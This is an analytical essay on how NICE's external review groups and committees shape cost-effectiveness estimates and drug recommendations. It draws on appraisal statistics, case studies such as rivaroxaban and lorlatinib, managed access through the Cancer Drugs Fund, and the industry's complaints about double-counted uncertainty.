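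These two percentages cover different sets of appraisals, because the 93 include 17 that never had a draft. Most of the 17 were easy decisions, with little for a reviewer's analysis to change. If all 44 of the influenced final recommendations came from the 76 appraisals with drafts, the final share would be 58%. Influence therefore fell, though perhaps by less than the difference between the two percentages.

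It fell mainly because companies responded to the drafts. In 60 of the 81 appraisals someone submitted more work after the draft, and in 58 of those 60 the draft had been negative. The committee rarely asked the review group for a specific analysis at this stage. Sometimes it asked the company for one, but most often the company revised its model or cut its price without being asked, and the review group then criticised the new version. By the final meeting the committee usually had newer ICERs to cite. The reviewers' original analyses still mattered indirectly, because they had shaped the committee's preferred assumptions, and companies often started their new analyses from those assumptions.

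Recommendations changed a great deal between the two stages. The table counts a medicine as recommended even if the committee limited it to some patients.

| | Draft guidance (81) | Final guidance, same 81 | Final guidance, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 14 | 53 | 72 |
| Not recommended | 67 | 28 | 28 |

The committee reversed 39 of its 67 negative draft decisions, or 58%. Kaltenthaler and colleagues put this at "almost half" because they divided by all 81 drafts, including the 14 positive ones, none of which became a refusal.

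Price cuts explain some of the reversals. In 23 appraisals the company offered a discount after a negative draft, through what NICE calls a patient access scheme, and 15 of those decisions became positive (65%). But the committee also reversed 24 of the 44 negative drafts that were not followed by a new discount (55%), so many companies won a recommendation with new analyses or evidence, or by accepting a narrower group of patients. The gap between the two rates may understate the effect of discounts, since companies probably offered them when their ICERs were hardest to bring down by other means.

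The source of the committee's preferred ICER shifted too.

| Source of the preferred ICER | Draft guidance (81) | Final guidance (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Review group | 29 (36%) | 27 (27%) |
| Company | 9 (11%) | 23 (23%) |
| Both | 7 (9%) | 17 (17%) |
| No preferred ICER | 31 (38%) | 24 (24%) |
| Unclear | 5 (6%) | 9 (9%) |

At the draft stage the committee preferred the reviewers' ICER about three times as often as the company's, but at the final stage it preferred the two almost equally often. Part of the change comes from the 19 appraisals without a draft, where the company's ICER was usually low. The company ICERs preferred at the final stage may also have been revised to include some of the reviewers' assumptions. Carroll and colleagues write that most of the preferred ICERs included estimates from both sides, but their table, which has the same figures as this one, contradicts that.

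### How many medicines NICE recommended above £30,000

Carroll and colleagues also state that NICE recommended 29 medicines with a preferred ICER above £30,000, then the top of its usual range. The fuller table in Kaltenthaler and colleagues' monograph does not support this.

| Preferred ICER in final guidance | Appraisals | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 or less | 37 | 37 |
| £20,000 to £30,000 | 6 | 6 |
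| Above £30,000 | 36 | 17 |
| None stated | 21 | 12 |

The figure of 29 adds the 17 medicines with ICERs above £30,000 to the 12 for which the committee stated no ICER. Some of those 12 may have been well below £30,000, and for at least one of them the committee had considered only costs. Therefore, only 17 of the 72 recommended medicines (24%) are known to have exceeded £30,000, not 29 (40%).

The conclusion that the threshold was only a guide still holds. When guidance gave a range of ICERs, the researchers recorded the lowest, so for these 17 medicines the whole range was above £30,000. The end-of-life rules can explain at most nine of them.

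### Rivaroxaban

The appraisal of rivaroxaban, Bayer's drug for preventing strokes in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), shows how a review can strongly influence a draft and have a less visible influence on the final decision. The main comparator was warfarin, an old, cheap drug whose dose doctors have to adjust after regular blood tests. Patients on rivaroxaban do not need these tests, so the cost of testing was central to Bayer's case. Edwards, Hamilton and colleagues reviewed Bayer's submission in *Rivaroxaban for the prevention of stroke and systemic embolism* (2011) and concluded that this cost affected the ICER more than any difference in effectiveness did.

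| Change to Bayer's model | ICER |
|---|---|
| None | £18,883 |
| Fewer blood tests for patients whose warfarin dose is well controlled | £27,281 |
| Utilities that fall with age | £24,262 |
| Risk of bleeding that depends on age | £17,599 |
| Different source for the risk of heart attack on aspirin | £19,721 |
| Different source for deaths after a heart attack | £18,751 |
| Remove double-counted testing costs after a bleed | £19,715 |
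| All six (the reviewers' base case) | £33,758 |
| All six, without the fixed costs of testing | £62,568 |

The last figure is so high because rivaroxaban's modelled benefit was only 0.034 QALYs per patient, or about 12 days in full health. Without the fixed costs, the lifetime cost of a patient on warfarin fell by just under £1,000, so the extra cost of rivaroxaban rose from £1,134 to £2,102 and the ICER nearly doubled.

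Carroll and colleagues counted 21 reviewer analyses of the comparison with warfarin and describe £62,568 as the top of a range of reviewer-preferred base cases. Edwards and colleagues presented it as an extra scenario, and it can be treated as an upper limit, partly because they could not correct two flaws in the model that probably made rivaroxaban look worse. The model removed all risk of further strokes and bleeds for six months after any such event, and it left out transient ischaemic attacks, brief episodes that resemble a stroke. Bayer had also counted only the trial's statistically significant results and assumed no difference on everything else. With all the trial's estimates, the ICER was £8,732 in Bayer's analysis, £20,444 in the reviewers' base case and £40,419 in the scenario without fixed costs.

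The reviewers also made a mistake in the summary of their report, which first gave £55,106 for the scenario without fixed costs. They corrected the figure in an erratum, NICE's *Rivaroxaban for the prevention of stroke and systemic embolism*, after Bayer had checked the report for factual errors.

In January 2012 the committee was "minded not to recommend" the drug, according to NICE's *Atrial fibrillation (stroke prevention)*. Cardiac Rhythm News' *NICE needs more evidence on rivaroxaban for prevention of stroke* reported that the committee thought the trial might have overestimated rivaroxaban's advantage over warfarin for UK patients. BioCentury's *NICE backs Xarelto in AF after Bayer provides new analyses* reported that Bayer then submitted a new model, which cut the yearly cost of testing from £535 to £242 per patient and adjusted the number of strokes and other events on warfarin to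 reflect the better control expected in British patients.

The review group had to assess Bayer's response between the close of consultation on 30 January and the committee's next meeting, due on 15 February. Its critique, *ERG's response to Bayer's comments on ACD* (Edwards, Hamilton and colleagues, 2012), is dated 7 February. The committee recommended the drug for everyone covered by the licence, with a final range from £2,870, Bayer's new figure, to about £29,500.

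Bayer's first ICER was already under £20,000, so it too would normally have led to a recommendation. The review found an inflated cost, and the committee ended up with a more realistic model, but the final decision was the one Bayer had originally asked for.

### Citing an analysis and being changed by it

The test that Kaltenthaler and colleagues used can understate or overstate the reviewers' influence. If the committee cites only the company's revised ICER, the researchers record no influence, even if the company revised its model because of the reviewers' objections. They may also count a decision as influenced when the committee cited an analysis that only confirmed what it was going to decide anyway. For example, a medicine with a company ICER of £60,000 would probably have received a negative draft without the reviewers' work.

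Another table in the monograph gives a rougher but more telling measure of the reviewers' effect. In 33 of the 81 appraisals with a draft, the company submitted an ICER of £20,000 or less. The committee agreed with that level in only nine of them, preferred an ICER above £20,000 in four, and did not settle on one in the other 20. So in 24 of the 81 drafts (30%), scrutiny moved a medicine out of the range in which NICE would normally recommend it. That is well below the 72% of drafts in which the reviewers' analyses had a clear influence. The 30% could understate the reviewers' effect, because some companies with ICERs between £20,000 and £30,000 could also have lost a positive draft, or overstate it, because committee members might have spotted some of the problems themselves. Neither publication reports how many of the 24 ended in refusal, which would be the closest measure of how often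 a review kept a medicine out of the NHS.

A proper test would compare similar appraisals with and without a review group, but all 100 had one. The seven reports with no new ICER are a poor substitute, because those groups still criticised the submission in writing and had opposite reasons for stopping there. The group that reviewed ivabradine, a heart failure drug, was satisfied with the company's estimates. The group that reviewed afatinib, for lung cancer, thought the model so flawed that correcting its minor faults would lend the results "misleading credibility".

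The researchers who did the counting also had an interest in the result. They worked at Sheffield, York, Southampton and Newcastle, and the Sheffield and York groups had written 31 of the 100 reports. Neither team extracted data from its own group's reports, and two researchers checked every extraction. These precautions reduce bias in the counts more than in the interpretation. Kaltenthaler and colleagues concluded that using the groups' reports "appears to be highly effective" because it gives committees the information they need. The documents show that committees used the information, but cannot show that it improved their decisions.

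NICE has also changed its process since the period these figures cover. In 2018 it added the technical engagement stage before the first meeting and let committee chairs recommend some medicines without a second meeting (Walton, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019). Companies may now settle some points before the first draft that they used to concede after it, so a repeat of the study could find a smaller gap between draft and final guidance. For later years, ABPI's *CONNIE* covers 112 appraisals completed by May 2025, but it relies on feedback from the companies.

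### Differences between review groups

The number of exploratory analyses depended partly on who did the review, or at least varied with it.

| Review group | Reports | Average analyses per report |
|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | 13 | 11.4 |
| BMJ | 8 | 10.4 |
| York | 18 | 9.6 |
| Peninsula | 4 | 9.5 |
| Southampton | 10 | 9.1 |
| Warwick | 5 | 8.8 |
| Aberdeen | 11 | 6.5 |
| Liverpool | 17 | 5.6 |
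| Kleijnen Systematic Reviews | 7 | 5.3 |
| West Midlands | 7 | 2.3 |

The averages for the smaller groups could easily be due to chance, and the West Midlands group stopped doing this work in 2010. The difference between York and Liverpool is less likely to be chance because each wrote at least 17 reports. Kaltenthaler and colleagues did not adjust for the disease, the year or the quality of the submission, so they could not tell whether the groups worked differently or received different kinds of submission.

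The counts depend partly on how the researchers grouped analyses. In the appraisal of dabigatran, another drug for preventing strokes, the reviewers tried three equally justified sources for the cost of blood tests and got three slightly different ICERs. The researchers counted these as one analysis, but they could have counted three. One change to a survival curve can also matter more than a dozen small changes to costs, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean a large effect.

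These differences could help to show whether the review itself changes outcomes, which the study left open. NICE, not the company, chooses the group. If the choice depends mostly on which group has time, then similar medicines go to groups with different habits, much as similar defendants may come before stricter or more lenient judges. If medicines reviewed by the more demanding groups were recommended less often, or at lower prices, that would be evidence of an effect. With four to 18 reports per group, 100 appraisals are too few for this comparison, but NICE has completed many more since.

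### Cancer drugs in Canada

Canada's review of cancer drugs offers a comparison with NICE. The company submits a model to the pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review, and a panel of independent health economists re-runs it and reports a low and a high ICER. Saluja, Jiao and colleagues (2021) compared these with the companies' figures in *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios*. They began with 149 submissions and kept 73 from 2012 to 2018, after excluding, among others, those with redacted or missing figures.

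| | Company | Panel's low estimate | Panel's high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ICER (Canadian dollars per QALY) | $134,241 | $166,382 | $365,018 |
| Drugs below $100,000 per QALY (of 73) | 25 | 16 | 4 |

The panel's average ICER was 24% above the companies' on its low estimate and 2.7 times as high on its high estimate. The company's ICER was below the panel's low estimate in 52 cases and within the panel's range in only 19. The two sides mostly agreed about the extra cost but disagreed about the extra benefit, chiefly because of how long the model ran. The panel thought the period was too long in 50 of the 73 models and shortened it in 49. Some of these models had patients surviving for 30 or 40 years without data to support it. The panel criticised the structure of only five models and revised it in two. Like English review groups, it found inputs easier to change than structure.

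Saluja and colleagues argued that the panel was unlikely to be biased, because its members were independent and changed from one review to the next. This is somewhat reassuring, but independent economists can share the same cautious conventions. Every company's ICER was below the panel's high estimate, but that means little because the panel intended that estimate as an upper limit.

Large changes to the ICER did not clearly change the recommendations. Saluja and colleagues cite an earlier study by Masucci and colleagues that found no statistically significant relationship between the common faults in companies' models and the Canadian committee's final recommendations. A modest sample can miss a real relationship, and the Canadian committee has no explicit threshold, so a rise of a quarter in the ICER may matter less there than in England. The committee's recommendations are also not binding,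 and public drug plans negotiate the price afterwards. Saluja and colleagues suggest that cost-effectiveness matters more in those negotiations than in the recommendation. If so, a critique that leaves the recommendation unchanged may still reduce what the public pays, and a count of changed recommendations would not include that saving.

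## 2016 onwards, discounts and provisional funding when the model cannot settle the matter

Re-running the model cannot settle some disagreements. When NICE appraised the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab for advanced cancer of the oesophagus, the committee found four ways of projecting survival credible, according to *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival*. The estimated gain ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 QALYs per patient, so for the same extra cost, the highest ICER would be more than twice the lowest. Nobody could know which projection was right until more of the trial's patients had died. In such cases, the company can cut its price until the medicine is good value even on the reviewers' assumptions, or the NHS can pay for the medicine temporarily while the company collects more data.

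### Confidential discounts

In the invented extrapolation example, a medicine that added £18,000 to the cost of care had an ICER of £30,000 if its effect lasted for life and £59,600 if it ended after two years. If the company takes £9,000 off the price, those ICERs fall to £15,000 and £29,800. The committee can then recommend the medicine without deciding how long the effect lasts. If the company was right that the effect lasts for life, it has given up a lot of revenue.

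In the study of 100 appraisals, companies offered new discounts after 23 of the negative drafts, and the practice is now routine in some fields. *Using 5 consecutive years of NICE guidance to describe the characteristics*, a review of guidance from 2016 to 2020, found that every cancer drug for a rare disease came with at least one commercial arrangement. The researchers could not find out how large the discounts were. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company won a recommendation by defending its assumptions or by cutting its price enough to offset the reviewers' doubts.

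NICE refused cetuximab for a form of advanced bowel cancer because its ICER exceeded £90,000, although the drug had raised median survival from 4.6 to 6.1 months, according to *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs*.

### Lorlatinib and the discount that depends on the decision

A discount can itself be disputed. NHS patients with one genetic type of lung cancer could already take Pfizer's drug lorlatinib as a second treatment, and the NHS bought it at a confidential discount. Pfizer then sought a recommendation for lorlatinib as a first treatment, and offered a larger discount on both uses if NICE agreed. *Schrodinger's Pricing* (Hodgson and Coughlan, 2026), written by the drug's reviewers, describes the problem this caused. Patients on existing care start with alectinib or brigatinib and may then move to lorlatinib, so lorlatinib's price affects both sides of the comparison.

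The real prices are secret, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a first course of alectinib costs £40,000, and lorlatinib afterwards costs £20,000 at the old price or £14,000 at the new one. Suppose also that starting with lorlatinib costs £75,000 in total and gains 0.5 QALYs.

| | Old price in existing care | New price in existing care |
|---|---|---|
| Lorlatinib first | £75,000 | £75,000 |
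| Alectinib first, lorlatinib second | £60,000 | £54,000 |
| Extra cost | £15,000 | £21,000 |
| ICER | £30,000 | £42,000 |

Pfizer used lorlatinib's old price when costing existing care. NICE's technical staff supported this, because the NHS would go on paying the old price if the committee refused. Hodgson and Coughlan wanted the new price used for both existing care and the new treatment. They argued that an appraisal should compare treatments at a single point in time, whereas Pfizer's method compared the situation before the decision with the one after it. Clinical experts also expected some patients to keep taking lorlatinib second, because of its side effects and because nobody knew whether starting with it worked better than taking several similar drugs in turn. A recommendation would make that sequence cheaper, so the ICER that had justified the recommendation would no longer apply.

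Both columns of the table are arithmetically correct. £30,000 is the cost per QALY of accepting Pfizer's whole offer instead of declining it, and £42,000 is the cost per QALY of giving lorlatinib first instead of second once the lower price applies. On these figures the NHS would do best to pay the lower price and keep lorlatinib as a second treatment, but Pfizer was not offering that. The committee accepted Pfizer's method and said formal guidance from NICE would help in future cases. Its choice is defensible, since it could only accept or refuse the offer. But the method lets a company lower its ICER by withholding a discount on a use the NHS already pays for.

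### Managed access, step by step

England set up the Cancer Drugs Fund in 2010 to pay for expensive cancer drugs that NICE had not appraised or had refused. Its annual budget was originally about US$256 million, but spending reached US$598 million in 2015/16, according to *Scoping Review of International Experience of a Dedicated Fund*. In July 2016 the government turned the fund into a managed access scheme. NICE now appraises every new cancer drug and decides which enter the fund.

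The process starts with the doubts that the reviewers and the committee raise in the first appraisal. Trigg and colleagues counted 108 uncertainties across 39 medicines that entered the fund. The most common were about long-term survival and whether the evidence applied to the patients the NHS would treat. The company can propose a way to collect the missing data. According to NICE's *Managed access*, NICE then assesses whether the plan is feasible, whether it could resolve the main doubts and how much work it would create for patients and the health system.

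If the committee agrees, the company signs a data collection agreement and a commercial agreement. The commercial agreement includes a further discount to offset the uncertainty, according to *Comparing Outcomes Pre- and Post-Cancer Drugs Fund* (Simmons, Lilley and Lee, 2022), a study of the first 18 appraisals to enter and leave the reformed fund. Managed access therefore usually combines a discount with provisional funding.

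Most of the new data come from a trial that was already running. Long-term survival was a main source of uncertainty in 94% of the appraisals Simmons and colleagues studied, and in all of those the company planned to use later results from the same trial. The Systemic Anti-Cancer Therapy data set, a national NHS database of cancer drug treatment, also records how long patients live and stay on treatment.

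Then the company submits an updated model, and NICE repeats the appraisal. The process takes longer than planned. The medicines that Simmons and colleagues studied spent an average of 2.7 years in the fund, although the agreements had allowed an average of 1.8 years for collecting data. *Bridging the Uncertainty*, by Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa, covered the 24 second appraisals from February 2022 to March 2025 and found a median of 43.6 months from entry to routine funding.

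### Recommended, but not resolved

Nearly all of these medicines stay in the NHS. NHS England's *Impact of the Cancer Drugs Fund (CDF) in Improving Cancer Survival* (2022) reports that 26 had left managed access and that NICE had recommended 22 of them for routine use. In the later set of 24, NICE recommended 23, five of them for a narrower group of patients.

The data often did not settle the doubts, however. Okediji, Austin and colleagues at NICE followed up the 30 uncertainties named in the data collection agreements for 12 randomly chosen medicines. They presented this preliminary evaluation, *Does Participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund Resolve Uncertainty*, in November 2026. NICE had resolved 37% of the uncertainties by the second appraisal and partly resolved 17%, while 47% remained. One reason is that the agreements often left out key uncertainties. Trigg and colleagues found that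 fewer than half covered all those the committee had identified.

A recommendation at the second appraisal is therefore poor evidence that the company's original prediction was right. The company may have cut its price again, or the committee may have been reluctant to withdraw a drug that doctors were already using.

The fund may also have encouraged companies to submit earlier. *An Assessment of the Maturity of Cancer Survival Data* (Kang, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) examined 301 cancer appraisals from 2011 to 2023. The share relying on highly immature survival data, meaning that fewer than 20% of the trial's patients had died, rose from 16% before the reform to 43% after it. After adjustment for changes in trial design, cancer stage and similar factors, the share rose from 25% to 40%, an increase that could be due to chance (P = 0.105). Medicines regulators were also approving drugs on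 earlier data in these years, so the fund is at most part of the explanation.

### The SMART pilot

Two full appraisals of the same medicine take a lot of work. In November 2026 NICE and NHS England launched a pilot of the Streamlined Managed Access Route for Therapies (SMART), which replaces the first appraisal with a shorter assessment. SMART grew out of schemes that a government and industry taskforce had developed under the trade deal with the United States. The UK government's *NHS patients get faster access to medicines under new pilots* announced those schemes in July.

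The pilot of a shorter NICE appraisal is meant to get a medicine to patients in about six months instead of a year, according to pharmaphorum's *UK pilots shorter NICE appraisal for new medicines*. To qualify, a medicine needs highly promising early data, a quick route into NHS use, a robust plan for collecting data in practice, and good value for money. NICE does its full evaluation only after the managed access period. Steve Williamson, who helps run NICE's managed access team, wrote that faster access "does not mean lowering standards" and that the pilot has financial safeguards for both the NHS and companies.

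Genetic Alliance UK, a charity representing people with genetic conditions, welcomed the idea in *NHS patients get faster access to medicines under new pilots*. It said patients had felt that the £340 million Innovative Medicines Fund, which supports managed access, was out of their reach.

NICE's statements in pharmaphorum's report do not mention a review group, so it is unclear what role one would have in the shorter assessment. The first critique produces the list of doubts that the data collection is supposed to address. If even a full review leads to incomplete agreements more than half the time, a shorter one could easily miss more doubts. NICE also has to judge value for money at the start, which requires a model or some substitute for one. If nobody independent tests that model, the NHS will depend on the financial safeguards until the full evaluation.

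### Checking survival curves against later results

The reviewers usually assume less benefit than the company does, and later trial results can show which side was closer. The most direct check is *A review and validation of overall survival extrapolation in health technology assessments* (Bullement, Meng and colleagues, 2018). It covers NICE's appraisals of immune checkpoint inhibitors, a class of cancer immunotherapy, up to the end of 2017, and identifies 11 with later results from the main trial. Ten of these had survival data at the time of the submission, and the later results added an average of 18 months of follow-up.

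They then compared the predicted and observed shares of patients alive at two dates. The first was the end of the original data. The second was halfway between the end of the original data and the end of the new data, on average about nine months after the first. A minus sign in the table means the curve predicted too few survivors.

| Error, in percentage points of patients alive | Company's curve (10 appraisals) | Review group's curve (5 appraisals) |
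|---|---|---|
| Average at the end of the original data | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Average at the halfway date | −1.9 | −2.7 |
| Range at the halfway date | −9.2 to +4.6 | −2.9 to −2.5 |
| Too few survivors, halfway date | 7 | 5 |
| Too many survivors, halfway date | 3 | 0 |

Both sides were slightly too pessimistic on average. The companies' errors went in both directions and were sometimes large, while all five of the review groups' curves were too low by nearly the same amount. The two columns cover different appraisals, so they cannot show which side predicted better. The reviewers had rejected or amended the company's curve for the new drug in 10 of the 11 appraisals, and the committee preferred the company's version to theirs only once. For this class of drug, the later data give little sign that the companies' curves were systematically too generous.

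The check is weaker than it looks, because nine months is a short time in a model that runs for decades. In the invented example, the exponential and log-logistic curves for the new treatment differ by only about 1.5 percentage points nine months after the trial ends, but by more than a year in average survival. So an error of the size Bullement and colleagues measured could occur with almost any long-term result.

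The study also tested only the new drug's curve. In the one appraisal where the reviewers accepted that curve, they objected that the company's curve for existing treatment was too low. MSD funded the study and employed three of its authors, and four of the 11 appraisals were of its drug pembrolizumab.

### Comparing the first appraisal with the second

Simmons and colleagues looked at both treatments, using the predictions from the appraisals before and after managed access. They could compare 13 medicines, 11 of them immunotherapies.

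| Average years of life per patient | Entering the fund | Leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 4.62 | 5.07 |
| Existing treatment | 3.32 | 3.62 |
| Difference | 1.30 | 1.46 |

The average gain grew by 12%, but individual gains rose for seven medicines and fell for six, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.45 years to an increase of 1.19. The largest proportional fall was 31%. If costs stayed the same and QALYs fell in proportion, that would raise the ICER by about 44%, enough to reverse many decisions. Simmons and colleagues concluded that NICE could often have recommended these drugs outright, but that follows only if a committee cares about the average across many drugs rather than the one it is appraising.

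Their figures mostly reflect the assumptions that the committee preferred, so they are weak evidence of whether the company or the review group was closer. The later figure is also a prediction, based on data from a somewhat longer period, and two estimates can agree because both rely on the same assumption about the distant future. Simmons and colleagues had to reconstruct four of the results from published survival graphs, although leaving those out made little difference. The industry's trade association supported the work.

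Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa, who work for a consultancy, likewise found that the gains companies submitted were broadly similar at entry and exit. NICE's staff found a less favourable pattern in their random sample, where the hazard ratio rose by an average of 0.05 for four of the 12 medicines. This ratio compares the rate of deaths or disease progression on the new treatment with the rate on the old one, so the rise means that these four medicines' advantage had shrunk a little.

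### Patients outside the trials

Trial results can also differ from what happens in ordinary NHS care, and a review of trial data alone will not detect this. *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access* (Claire, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports work by NICE's Decision Support Unit that put NHS treatment records into the models of medicines leaving the fund. The medicines included immunotherapies and targeted drugs for breast, lung and ovarian cancer.

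NHS patients typically died sooner than trial patients and often stopped treatment sooner. When both happened, the lower drug cost could offset the lost survival and leave the ICER about the same. When survival was worse but the cost was similar, the ICER rose sharply. With NHS data, the ICER was at least 20% higher than the trial-based figure in five appraisals, and 199% higher in one of them. It changed by less than 5% in four and fell in two, including by 22% for tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia. The unit judged that the NHS figures would probably have influenced the committee in five of the 11 appraisals.

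These cases cannot show how common the problem is, because the unit chose appraisals in which NHS outcomes seemed to differ from the trial. The database also usually has results only for the new medicine, so the unit had to assume that the medicine's advantage over existing treatment was the same as in the trial. The results suggest that companies and review groups can make the same error, since both start from the trial's patients. Claire and colleagues recommended that companies routinely include an analysis based on NHS records in the second appraisal, or justify leaving it out.

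### The medicines nobody checks

Most of the later data come from managed access, which covers an unusual selection of medicines. Kang and colleagues estimated that, since the reform, 30% of cancer appraisals with highly immature survival data led to a recommendation for the fund, compared with 12% of those with mature data. The medicines also have to look potentially good value. If NICE refuses a medicine outright, there is no second appraisal that could show the reviewers were too harsh. If NICE recommends one for routine use, it rarely reviews it thoroughly later, so optimistic predictions also go unnoticed.

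Some of the worst predictions may be missing from the comparison even among drugs in the fund. Olaratumab, for a soft tissue cancer, lost its licence while in the fund, and the company that makes a bladder cancer drug ended the drug's second appraisal. Simmons and colleagues therefore had no later estimate to compare with the original for either drug.

A fair test would include every appraisal from a given period, whatever NICE decided, and cover several classes of drug. Researchers independent of drug companies and review groups would record the manufacturer's and the review group's survival predictions for both treatments at the first committee meeting, then wait until most of the trial's patients had died. They would put the observed survival into the original model, at the original price, and see whose ICER was closer to the result.

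Bullement and colleagues could use the reviewers' curves in only five appraisals because the other reports did not show them clearly or for long enough. They asked manufacturers and reviewers to publish their preferred curves over the model's whole period. Treatment switching, which also complicated the pemetrexed appraisal, is harder to deal with than poor reporting because more patients in the comparison group may start taking the new drug once a trial reports good results.

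## 2022 onwards, the dispute over whether reviewers are too cautious

Later survival data exist for only a few medicines, so they cannot show whether reviewers are generally too cautious. The dispute has mostly been about how often committees adopt the reviewers' figures, which is easier to count. Drug companies think committees do this too readily, while some academics think NICE has become too lenient. Both arguments centre on the manual that NICE published in January 2022.

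### What the 2022 manual changed

The manual renamed the review groups External Assessment Groups, but they still mainly critique the company's submission. It changed their work more by replacing the 2009 end-of-life rules with severity weights of 1.2 and 1.7.

Because the weight depends on how patients fare on existing treatment, a reviewer who changes that estimate can now move the ICER in two ways. In this invented example, the new treatment costs £14,400 more than the old one:

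| | Company | Review group |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs expected without the disease | 13 | 13 |
| QALYs on existing treatment | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Share of QALYs lost | 85.4% | 83.8% |
| Severity weight | 1.2 | 1 |
| QALYs on the new treatment | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| QALYs gained, after weighting | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| ICER | £20,000 | £36,000 |

The two sides differ by only 0.2 QALYs, but the review group's figure puts the loss just under the 85% cut-off for severity weighting. Without weighting, the same difference would have raised the ICER from £24,000 to £36,000.

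Companies and committees have started to disagree more often about the weight. According to ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2024), they agreed on it in 49 of the 52 appraisals that finished before April 2024, but in only 12 of the next 19. Companies blamed committees' cautious modelling assumptions and thin evidence on rare diseases.

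Under the manual, committees should also accept more uncertainty when evidence is hard to collect, as it can be for children's medicines, rare diseases and complex new technologies. A reviewer still has to point out that a trial was small or had no comparison group, and the committee then decides how much that matters.

### The end of technical engagement

In 2023 NICE revised its rules on technical engagement, the stage for settling disputes before the committee meets, and the stage has since almost disappeared. ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) records it in 35 of 45 appraisals that finished in 2023/24, 4 of 47 in 2024/25 and none of the first 11 in 2025/26. In five appraisals NICE skipped it even though the company had asked for it.

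Companies said the step had helped to resolve at least some of the main issues in 32 of the 44 appraisals that had it. Dropping it saves time before the first meeting, but some of that time may be lost later. Appraisals averaged 1.56 committee meetings in 2023/24 and 1.82 in early 2025/26, when nine of the 11 needed two. The ABPI suspects that committees have become more risk averse and prefer to meet again before deciding. Committees may also be using the second meeting for work that used to be done before the first.

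### The industry's case

The ABPI did not object to most of the new rules. Its *NICE Methods and Process Review Outcome* (2022) welcomed the severity weights in principle and the greater tolerance of uncertainty. The ABPI's main complaint now is that committees do not use the flexibility the manual gives them, although it also thinks the severity cut-offs are too strict.

The evidence comes from a survey in which companies describe their own completed appraisals. The 2025 report covers 112 appraisals, 54% of those NICE concluded between August 2022 and May 2025. In 78, the company could tell which ICER the committee had based its decision on. In 46 of those, that ICER was closer to the reviewers' estimate than to the company's.

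| Year of final guidance | Deciding ICER clear | Closer to the reviewers' figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 4 | 2 |
| 2023/24 | 31 | 17 (55%) |
| 2024/25 | 33 | 23 (70%) |
| 2025/26, to May | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Total | 78 | 46 (59%) |

Companies also gave details of individual disputed inputs in 21 appraisals. The committee accepted most of the reviewers' assumptions in 13 of these and most of the company's in three. In four it split them evenly between the two sides or chose values in between, and one company left the answer blank.

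Companies also see caution in the threshold that the committee compares its chosen ICER with. They reported that the committee had used a threshold of £24,000 or less in 45 of 81 single technology appraisals, when the range was £20,000 to £30,000. In *NICE decision-making ICER threshold analysis*, an ABPI-funded study, Taylor, Batteson and Critchlow (2025) estimated that the average threshold committees applied fell from £27,065 in 2010–2015 to £26,210 in 2016–2021 and £24,427 in 2022–2024.

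The promise to accept more uncertainty seems to have had limited effect. Companies said committees had accepted more uncertainty in 25 of the 112 appraisals, and in seven of those they could not tell how this had affected the decision. Even when a committee had accepted more uncertainty, the threshold was at the low end or below £20,000 in eight of the 18 cases where it was known. Companies asked ten times for a lower discount rate and never got one.

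The survey may also miss the worst cases. Appraisals that NICE terminates, usually because the company made no submission or withdrew, make up about a fifth of its work programme, and the survey has only just begun to collect data on them. If companies give up when they expect a refusal, the completed appraisals understate the problem. NICE, however, wrote in a board paper quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Is the government's pricing dispute with industry affecting medicines access for patients?* that terminations reflect the fact that not every product will be cost-effective.

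### Counting the same doubt twice

The ABPI's most interesting criticism is that committees double count uncertainty. It says that a committee unsure about an input first picks a cautious value, which raises the ICER, and then cites the same uncertainty as a reason to apply a lower threshold.

The earlier invented survival example shows how much difference this can make. The new treatment added £18,000 to the cost of care and gained 0.60 QALYs if its effect lasted for life, or about 0.50 if it lasted five years. The table gives the highest extra cost per patient that the committee would accept under the old range.

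| | Threshold of £30,000 | Threshold of £20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect lasts for life | £18,000 | £12,000 |
| Effect lasts five years | £14,900 | £9,900 |

The cautious assumption alone reduces the acceptable extra cost by £3,100, and the lower threshold alone reduces it by £6,000. Together they reduce it by £8,100, nearly half.

Whether this is an error depends on how the committee arrived at five years. If its best guess was that the effect lasts for life, and it chose five years to be cautious, the ICER already includes a penalty for uncertainty and a lower threshold adds another. But if five years was its best guess, the lower threshold is its only allowance for the risk that the effect lasts, say, two years.

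The reason for lowering the threshold under uncertainty is harder to explain. A committee that cared only about total health across many medicines would use its best estimate each time and let the errors cancel out. The usual reason for caution is that a wrong approval is harder to reverse than a wrong refusal. The NHS finds it hard to withdraw a medicine once patients are taking it, whereas a company that has been refused can come back with a lower price or better data. That justifies one allowance for uncertainty, in the threshold, but not a second, unstated one in the model's inputs.

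A committee could avoid the suspicion by stating its best estimate for each disputed input, and separately stating how much it had lowered the threshold because of uncertainty and why.

### How far the figures support the charge

Companies reported double counting in seven of the 35 appraisals where the ABPI asked about it. The question was new, so there are no earlier figures to compare. The ABPI defined double counting as taking "risk-averse assumptions" together with a low threshold, and left companies to judge which assumptions were risk averse. A company that has just had to cut its price has an incentive to answer yes, so it is notable that companies did not report double counting in the other 28 appraisals.

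If roughly 59% of deciding ICERs are closer to the reviewers' figure and 56% of thresholds are low, about a third of appraisals would combine the two even if they were unrelated. Companies alleged double counting in only a fifth of appraisals, so they apparently did not consider every such combination unfair. The comparison is rough because the samples differ.

The rise from 55% to 70% is also weak evidence. With 31 appraisals in one year and 33 in the next, a change at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Adding the ten appraisals from early 2025/26 to the later year lowers its share to 63%. The ABPI itself notes that the latest data look more balanced, that it cannot establish a trend from the incomplete years, and that companies may have been selective about which appraisals they described in detail.

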